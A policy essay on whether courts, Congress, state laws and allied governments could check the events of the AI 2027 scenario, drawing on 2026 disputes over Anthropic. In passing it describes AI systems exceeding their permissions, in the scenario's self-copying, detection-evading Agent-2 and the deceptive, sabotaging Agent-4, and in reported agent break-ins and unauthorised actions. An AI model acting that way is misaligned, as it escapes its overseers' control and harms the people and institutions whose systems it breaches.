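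Still, the litigation changed what happened to Anthropic. Lin's rulings blocked the government-wide ban and the order that cut Anthropic off from military contractors' unrelated business. But the company lost its place in the Pentagon's own supply chain, and for that "the government only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled five days before the Pentagon's deadline for ending all activity that involved Anthropic, which Mondaq gives as 30 September.

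In September Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", which was true because the designation under the second statute was still legally in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* presents this as a rebuff to a federal judge, but the post is poor evidence that the Pentagon would disobey a court. Truman faced a clearer test of obedience, and he complied by returning the mills.

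Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A more recent decision is evidence against this, as Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported in early December that the same court had let stand a panel ruling allowing faster deportations. Anthropic's petition was still pending in late November, nine months after the original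 directives.

### Whether a rival would sue

The assumption that nobody sues looks weaker after 2026. Anthropic filed its cases ten days after the directives. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket also lists briefs supporting Anthropic from trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. But Anthropic was facing a punishment, while the executives in *AI 2027* get token payments and seats in the new project. Other developers in 2026 preferred to negotiate. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

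One company holding out is enough to start a court case. If each of the five companies independently has a 70% chance of accepting the president's offer, the chance that all five accept is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. The decisions would not really be independent, because executives watch one another, and a president who had already won over three of them would find the other two easier to persuade. But shareholders might also sue a board that gave up a valuable business for a token sum.

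A successful lawsuit by one rival would not necessarily stop the whole transfer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to make injunctions no broader than the plaintiffs need. If the five rivals contribute equally to OpenBrain's rise from 20% to 50% of the world's compute, and a judge blocks the transfer from one of them, OpenBrain still reaches 44%. The hopeful ending would probably still be possible at that level, but it would be doubtful if all five sued and won.

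### Why courts could matter less than they did in 2026

The government in *AI 2027* could point to a more frightening emergency than Truman or Hegseth could. A judge who hears that an injunction may hand superintelligence to Beijing will hesitate to grant it, and the D.C. Circuit deferred to the government when much less was at stake. The best evidence that courts might still rule against the government is that Pine and Lin both did so while American forces were fighting.

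Secrecy limits courts more than deference does. None of the few people who know what Agent-2 can do has an obvious injury to sue over. Lawsuits over secret surveillance show what happens before and after a leak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and activists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls could not sue, because they couldn't show that it was. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked proof that the government was collecting phone records in bulk under a different programme, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued within a week. An appeals court found that programme unlawful in May 2015, almost two years after the leak.

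The October whistleblower in *AI 2027* might likewise make a lawsuit possible, but the case would be harder. Agent-4 endangers everyone on Earth, and federal courts generally reject plaintiffs whose only injury is one they share equally with everybody else. It also isn't clear which law OpenBrain breaks by running a suspect model on its own computers. Judges can't enforce a duty that no legislature has written, so the courts' power here depends on Congress and the states.

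An executive branch that runs on AI could also weaken courts. Judges rely on officials to carry out their orders, and those officials can refuse an unlawful instruction, leak a memo or resign. If AI systems do their work, fewer people can object. The executive could also use AI to draft a new order, with a new legal basis, as soon as a judge struck down the old one. After the Pentagon lost in court on one statute, a second was enough to keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. Courts could use AI to read and write faster, but both sides would still need time to gather evidence and answer each other. None of the 2026 rulings depended on AI in the executive branch, so this part of the argument remains a forecast.

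### The steps a court could stop

The table applies the three requirements (a plaintiff, a known act and obedience) to the main steps in *AI 2027*.

| Step in the scenario | Who could sue | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|
| President moves rivals' compute to OpenBrain | The rivals | Block it within weeks, if they sue |
| White House favours OpenBrain as its supplier | The rivals | Little, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendor |
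| OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini | People whom the model harms | Act mostly after the harm |
| OpenBrain uses Agent-2 in secret | Nobody who knows of it | Almost nothing |
| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after the leak | Unclear | Little before the window closes |
| Agent-5 takes over much of the economy and the arms build-up | Many people | Issue orders that officials under its influence may ignore |

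Courts have the most power over an open seizure of property, which occurs only in the hopeful slowdown ending, and the least over the secret use of models inside OpenBrain, which leads towards catastrophe in the race ending. A realistic role for judges would therefore leave the race ending almost unchanged and make the slowdown ending harder to reach as written. If the rivals won in court, OpenBrain would have to manage without the extra compute, and the committee would have to choose between hurrying the safety work and letting DeepCent catch up. The ruling would also leave five other American companies with their own chips and models, which Buterin's defences need to have a chance. Whether that would be a better world than the slowdown ending depends mostly on how soon those companies could build a model as capable as OpenBrain's and whether theirs would be any safer.

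## Congress and the state legislatures

In *AI 2027*, no legislature imposes a duty on OpenBrain that a court could enforce. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team in October 2027, but the narrative never shows anyone testifying. In the slowdown ending, Congress also approves a few payments for workers who lost their jobs. State law appears only in the footnote that dismisses Congress, as something the White House can override for OpenBrain.

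Other events in the scenario would require action by Congress, but none is described. In August 2027 the White House calms the public with job training and unemployment insurance, which need funding that only Congress can approve. In July 2028 the American and Chinese governments agree on a treaty, and by August chip factories are converting to comply, without a Senate vote. When the opposition candidate argues in September 2028 that Congress should control the AIs, the vice president replies that it would be "much too slow". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this answer mostly satisfies the public.

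The payments to workers are evidence against the vice president's view. The scenario compares them to the COVID payments, the first round of which Congress approved in March 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. Congress can therefore pass a law in much less than the two months between the October leak and the end of the critical window, at least when the president also wants it.

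### What a legislature can do, and how fast

| Power | Usual time | A fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Weeks with a willing witness, years through the courts | A hearing 35 days after a news story (2026) |
| Appropriations | Once a year, often months late | An end to the bombing of Cambodia about three months after the first House vote (1973) |
| Federal statute | Months to years | Two weeks (2020) |
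| Senate consent to a treaty | Several months to years | Seven weeks for a nuclear test ban (1963) |
| State statute | About a year from introduction to taking effect | At once, if two-thirds of California's legislators agree |

Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena on their own authority in a day, and a chief executive who cares about public opinion will often appear soon afterwards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the *New York Times* broke a national-security scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 29 October 2026, and that he was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Other inquiries start later. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into another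 AI company in July. Hawley opened the inquiry nearly two months after the breach was publicly disclosed. The same delay in *AI 2027* would use up almost all the time that Congress has after the leak.

A witness who refuses to testify can cause a much longer delay. The committee then has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena or refer the case to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. OpenBrain's executives probably could not publicly refuse for that long, but the administration officials on Congress's list could.

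Congress has more leverage over a president through spending bills than through ordinary bills, because he needs the rest of the budget. In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a spending bill that cut off funds for bombing Cambodia, and within days he accepted a version that ended the bombing on 15 August. In *AI 2027*, an amendment to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract creates the Oversight Committee, and the leak comes in October 2027, the month the new federal budget year begins. Congress could refuse to fund the contract unless outside evaluators examined Agent-4. Ending the funding outright would be a mistake, because OpenBrain has private customers and investors and would keep running the model, and the government could lose its seats on the committee.

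Congress can bind OpenBrain directly by statute, but the president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the race ending, the veto is a bigger obstacle than the legislative calendar.

A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, eight and a half months after President Obama signed it in 2010. At that pace, the treaty of July 2028 would take effect in spring 2029, too late to help the vice president win in November. The White House could call the deal an executive agreement and skip the Senate. But a 1961 law bars the president from accepting militarily significant limits on American arms without a treaty or an act of Congress, and a deal that replaces the chips behind both countries' robot armies seems to impose such a limit. Because superintelligence would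 already have arrived, the delay would affect the election result more than human survival.

States have power over companies operating within their borders and over the land and electricity that data centres need. In November 2026 voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such measures can slow the growth of compute and so delay the events in a scenario. They have little effect on a model already running in a finished data centre, as OpenBrain's is in 2027.

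### The attempt to override state law

Pre-emption is the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. The White House has spent more than a year trying to pre-empt state AI laws and has repeatedly needed Congress, which *AI 2027* dismisses in a footnote.

In July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year, of which states enacted 131.

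President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over them and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the order did almost nothing by itself and that the resulting court cases could take years. They thought the executive branch had few ways to make states comply unless Congress acted.

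Colorado is the best test so far. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which the order had criticised by name. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The result seems to be a win for the White House, and the threat of a long lawsuit may have contributed to it. The suits were not the only cause, however, because Colorado had already delayed the Act and was working on amendments when Trump signed the order.

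In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would bar states from regulating AI development but still let them decide where companies build data centres. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) called the request a wish list and noted that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had signed a letter earlier that month asking the White House to stop blocking state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

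A narrower bill has come closer to succeeding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His objection fits the timeline of *AI 2027*, in which a three-year freeze starting in January 2027 would last from the completion of Agent-2 until a few months before Consensus-1 kills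 almost everyone.

### What state law would require of OpenBrain

OpenBrain's staff work from an office in San Francisco, so California's SB 53 would apply to the company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, about six months after *AI 2027* came out, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

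| Date in *AI 2027* | Event | State laws in force | Duty of a company that keeps the model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for research | California | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of internal-use risks |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 | California, New York | As above, and report serious incidents to both states |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | California, New York | Probably no report to California, which counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury |
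| September 2027 | Researchers find signs of sabotage by Agent-4 | California, New York | Report within 15 days to California and 72 hours to New York, if the signs meet the legal definitions |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 arrives in the slowdown ending | California, New York, Illinois | As above, plus the annual audit |

SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release. A law that applied only at release would miss most of the plot. OpenBrain would avoid the public report that SB 53 requires before each new model's release by keeping Agent-2 to itself. But a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, by default every three months. OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could break into other servers, copy itself there and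 avoid detection. That finding belongs in such a summary, so the agency could have it by April, six months before the *New York Times* does. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, but the agency may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also comes close to covering what Agent-4 does in September. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's lawyers would say that the evidence is circumstantial, and the alignment researchers who wrote the memo would disagree. The law protects staff who work on such risks if they take their concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not if they leak them to a newspaper. If the whistleblower went to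 the attorney general in September, an official with the power to sue would know about Agent-4 weeks before the leak, although the public might not.

None of these duties would make OpenBrain stop using Agent-4. The company writes its own risk assessments and can make the summaries vague. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, one millionth of the $1 trillion that OpenBrain is worth by 2026 in the scenario. The White House could also put secrecy terms in the Pentagon contract and argue that these terms override a state's right to be told. State laws have also had little visible effect on the pace of development. Bateman and colleagues observed at the end of 2025 that AI companies had gained trillions of dollars in value during the years they complained about a patchwork of rules. The laws therefore give little reason to move the scenario's dates, though there is good reason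 to doubt that OpenBrain could comply with them and still keep every outsider ignorant until October.

California's SB 813 would have done less in this situation. The bill, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private expert bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified companies a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, and a company that keeps its best model secret has little reason to ask for it.

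### Congress after the midterms

The narrative of *AI 2027* does not mention the November 2026 elections. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In the exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The new Congress meets in January 2027, the month in which OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario.

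This gives more power to the opposition legislators who, in the scenario's October entry, want to stop AI. If their party controls both chambers, its members chair the committees, issue the subpoenas and write the spending bills. They could also investigate before any leak. Democrats and allied groups have already named AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for investigation, according to Lau and colleagues, and a chair who asked in the spring which models a company was using internally could expose Agent-2. OpenBrain's rivals could also take their call for regulation to a receptive committee after the president fails to back it in July 2027.

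New laws are harder to pass. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump answered the results with a picture of a red cap bearing the word "VETO", though *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) notes that he also promised to work across the aisle. With every member voting, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A united Democratic Party would need 31 House Republicans, or about 18% of them, and 11 of the 44 Republican senators. That much Republican support would be unlikely in an ordinary year, but much less so after a front-page story about a rogue AI, given that Hawley is already co-sponsoring a bill with a Democrat that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

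Democrats are also divided on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. This partly supports the scenario's portrayal of Congress as too divided. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI caucus that plans to assess incidents quickly and brief their colleagues, which could shorten the response time, though the caucus can't bind anyone.

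By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development in September but warned that it might take a while. The bills waiting for the new Congress differ most in whom they leave to decide:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would cover Agent-4 exactly, but the secretary works for the president, who in the race ending wants OpenBrain to continue.
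- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the homeland security secretary order it after certain disasters. The same problem applies.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would itself pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. It would take the first decision away from the president, which also makes his veto more likely.

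Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That process drives everything in *AI 2027* from Agent-2 onwards. The president would have to sign the bill first, but an audit of the process in early 2027 would do more to change the scenario's ending than a hearing in October.

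### Friedman's objection to AI 2040

*AI 2040* requires more of American institutions than *AI 2027* does, because its president has to hold AI back for a decade. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan has an alarmed president quickly take command of the AI companies, reorganise their compute and commit the country to inspections by China. He objects that the United States is "not a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and money, courts hear property claims, agencies have overlapping powers, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate has to consent to treaties. Winning an election does not give a president the staff or legal authority needed to run such a system.

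Friedman's more original point is about state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. He argues that a frightened government can't create this capacity at will, because it is specific to particular tasks. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly but is bad at letting outsiders check what it does. The United States has stronger courts and private expertise but is bad at directing industry. In his view, the plan wrongly assumes that each country has the other's strengths.

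The plan is presented as a recommendation, which answers part of this. By Friedman's account, its authors individually give it only a 3–15% chance of happening and put the risk that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. They also propose that independent evaluators supply the technical knowledge agencies lack. Friedman accepts that this would help with knowledge but says evaluators can't supply legal authority or enforcement. He is right about that, and a recommendation has to show who would pass the necessary laws even if its authors think the plan is unlikely to happen.

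His list is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he doesn't estimate how long any of these bodies would take. A president backed by a frightened public might get a law in weeks, as in 2020, and treaty consent in two months, as in 1963. The harder problem is making the deal last. A 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year, and a deal in force by 2030 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman proposes starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections, backed by domestic legislation that can outlast a change of leaders. That would take longer to set up than an executive order, but a new president could cancel the order on his first day and would need both chambers to repeal the law.

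## Allied governments

In *AI 2027*, America's allies find out about the most capable models late and never use the power they have. By May 2027 the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the allies as "out of the loop". Under an agreement with Britain, OpenBrain shows its models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, before deploying them. But OpenBrain counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so the British government doesn't hear about a model that the company uses only internally.

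In August the White House gives its Five Eyes partners, the English-speaking countries that share intelligence with the United States, some useful information and limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3. It wants their goodwill in case of a conflict. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are not in the Five Eyes and receive nothing in the narrative, although Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. In October the allies realise the Americans have been showing them obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. But no ally stops a shipment of chips, closes a base or holds back intelligence, and none has a seat on the Oversight Committee.

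### What each side can withhold

An ally could affect the story by five main routes, and on each of them Washington has something to withhold in return.

| Route | What the ally can withhold | What Washington can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Its testers' skills and findings | The models |
| Hosting data centres | Land, power and permission to operate | Advanced chips and cloud contracts |
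| Sharing intelligence | What its own agencies learn | American intelligence |
| Controlling exports | Chips, memory, chipmaking machines and materials | Processors, models, cloud services and military protection |
| Joining an agreement | Its signature, and inspections on its territory | Membership of American-led technology groups |

Allies have almost no leverage over OpenBrain through hosting data centres, because the company's are spread across the United States. Withholding intelligence is the fastest way for an ally to apply pressure, since an agency can stop passing on reports within a day, but a small country probably loses more than the United States does when the exchange stops.

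Export controls would hurt more, but slowly, because OpenBrain would keep the chips it already has. If its stock would otherwise double in a year, and allies cut off all new chips at the end of February 2027, OpenBrain would have about 44% less compute at the end of December than without the cut-off. If they waited until the end of October, it would have about 11% less. Like a court order against OpenBrain alone, a cut-off could also give China the lead, because DeepCent already relies on older, smuggled and home-made chips. Threatening a cut-off would be more useful, because it could push Washington towards a treaty with China that binds both countries.

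The scenario also overlooks American bases in allied countries. The people who want to keep using Agent-4 tell the committee that a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Allies matter to both options. In 1960 the United States agreed to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, except in Japan's own defence. American bombers could fly from elsewhere, so a Japanese refusal would make strikes harder but not impossible. The duty to consult would still give the Japanese government a reason to ask in October what the strikes were for.

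### The ban on Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreigners' access to American AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, but Fable was on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos had some safeguards removed and was available only to selected organisations.

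Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

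Anthropic and the White House disagreed about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws it had seen this method uncover were minor and that other public models could find them too. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

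The Commerce Department's legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this letter was legally weaker. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

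Neither source of authority settles whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Members of the House sent the department a letter on 18 June asking it to identify its authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

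The White House in *AI 2027* would have a stronger legal case. OpenBrain's foreign employees could work directly with the weights of Agent-2, and giving someone the weights probably counts as a release. An export order could therefore remove many of the people at the company who might warn an allied government.

### What the allies did about it

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The other Five Eyes partners also lost access, and AISI reportedly did too, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Mark Carney, Canada's prime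 minister, blaming "overreliance on certain models". Carney also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis.

The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

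The settlement was therefore between Washington and the company. Allied complaints may have made the ban more embarrassing, but no ally won an exemption in 18 days of trying. This is good evidence for the scenario's premise that allied outrage changes little by itself. It is weaker evidence about what allies could do by using their power, because none of them threatened to withhold anything important.

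European leaders in the scenario demand a pause, but allied governments in June 2026 mostly wanted their access back. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at that month's G7 summit, and France announced that its civil service would use a tool from Mistral, a French developer. An American president could exploit this by offering Agent-3 to a few allies in return for silence. Some would probably accept, as the Five Eyes seem to in the scenario's August. A frightening incident could change their priorities, though. The Fable dispute concerned a software flaw, whereas the scenario's October leak concerns a model that may be deceiving its makers.

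The ban also showed a limit on Washington's power, because the government could not cut off foreigners that evening without cutting off Americans too. That gave allies some protection, but it will weaken as developers learn to check who their users are. By the end of June Anthropic could already serve a short list of approved American organisations and nobody else.

### Whether Britain would be in the dark

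AISI had more access in 2026 than the word "dark" suggests. In April it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general release. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release.

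These tests show that a developer can keep a model from the public and still share it with the British government. They don't show that AISI sees models that no outsider will ever use, which are the ones the scenario's agreement leaves out. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners and OpenAI was about to release Astra, so both companies were planning some external deployment, whereas OpenBrain plans none for Agent-2.

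AISI's access is also voluntary. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", because he thinks Washington increasingly regards its AI lead as a security asset. This could be an exception, especially as OpenAI had shown Astra to the same testers days before.

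Britain has some bargaining power because its testers are good. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. A developer or an American agency that shuts it out loses the help of some of the best people at finding dangerous behaviour. But Britain would lose more by refusing to test, since it would learn nothing and the developer could release the model anyway. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law of that kind would apply to Agent-2 only if it covered internal use, and OpenBrain could avoid it by staying out of Britain.

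The agreement in *AI 2027* should help London sooner than it does in the narrative. The public release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027 is an external deployment even by OpenBrain's definition. Outside evaluators get the model a week earlier, and if OpenBrain honours its agreement, AISI's staff test it then too. About three months before the leak, they would know that a larger Agent-3 exists. British ministers could then ask Washington for the full model and warn other governments if Washington refused. The scenario doesn't explain why they don't.

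### Finding out from an incident

An ally can also learn that an AI system is dangerous when it does damage on the ally's own computers. In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary hearing examined a case in which an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia had a legitimate interest in the case, with or without a testing agreement, because the files were its own.

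A parliament's powers mostly stop at the border. It can question its own officials and a company's local staff, but it can't force engineers in San Francisco to testify. A hearing can still put facts on the public record that an American committee or a plaintiff could use. *AI 2027* describes no break-in by an AI model abroad before the October leak, even though Agent-2 is able to break into outside servers. A break-in in the spring would give an allied government several more months to respond, if its investigators could identify the model responsible.

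### Third countries in AI 2040

The plan in *AI 2040* needs allies much more than *AI 2027* does, because the United States and China can't control the world's compute alone. The agreement would start with those two countries and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the interview with Kokotajlo. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

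Friedman quotes the scenario as calling worldwide participation "surprisingly easy" and thinks this assumes away a set of political conflicts. He calls Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands "constitutive of the problem", because the deal can't work without what they control. They would bargain over access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and their industries' share of the profits.

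The supply chain's concentration is one argument for the plan's optimism, but it helps those inside the chain as much as those who want to monitor it. Astral Codex Ten calls control over new chips "easy" because only a few companies can design them. If only a handful of factories can supply the chips, inspectors have few places to visit, but each government that hosts one can demand major concessions for letting them in.

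The record on chip export controls suggests that these governments would join, but slowly. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls, which took effect in July and September 2023. The request in *AI 2040* would be larger, since it would also limit the allies' own AI industries, but it would come from Washington and Beijing together, and few countries could risk refusing both. "Surprisingly easy" is therefore more believable as a claim about which countries would eventually sign than about how soon they would. Friedman says the plan allows roughly three years to get from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's compute, so a year of negotiation would use up about a third of the available time.

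The plan also puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed the rival country could destroy them without starting a world war. Friedman objects that this treats the hosts as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He adds that a site built to be easy to destroy may tempt someone to strike first during a false alarm. The Canadian government would have to persuade voters to accept both a Chinese installation and the risk of an American attack on it. It would also control the land and the electricity, so it could decide to shut the site down itself. Relying on a host that both sides trusted to cut the power might be safer than relying on missiles.

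### Bargaining as a group

No ally can do much alone, so several proposals would have them act together. Early in 2026, Carney argued for a coalition of middle powers, meaning states that have enough money, technology or market size to bargain over AI but are not one of the two superpowers. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (Bergen and Nussbaum) describes such a coalition, in which Britain, Canada and European countries would join Japan and South Korea to share computing resources and use their supply-chain companies as leverage.

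Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) supports the coalition but opposes using its members' exports as leverage. The United States depends on these countries for lithography machines, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, while they depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings thinks open threats would provoke the confrontation a coalition should avoid. It expects Washington to react even to a friendly coalition, perhaps by adding conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts or by using security ties to discourage members. It therefore recommends stockpiles, several suppliers, and software that can move between clouds, so that no single government can halt the coalition's most important work.

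This is sensible advice for a country that wants to keep its hospitals running through another Fable ban. It would do little to stop OpenBrain, because a coalition that promises never to withhold its machines gives up its main influence over what the Americans build. It would also be slow, since Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry that plans its first major model for about fiscal 2028. Washington could still obstruct Noetra, because its cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

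More ambitiously, the middle powers could build their own frontier models. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that pooling their existing, planned and achievable compute would probably give them enough to do so within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. In *AI 2027*, the countries outside the United States and China together have as much compute as OpenBrain, but not all of it belongs to allies, and OpenBrain's algorithms are far ahead. A pooled project might still give outsiders the independent AI that Buterin's defences require. It would also add a competitor to the race, which could bring superintelligence sooner.

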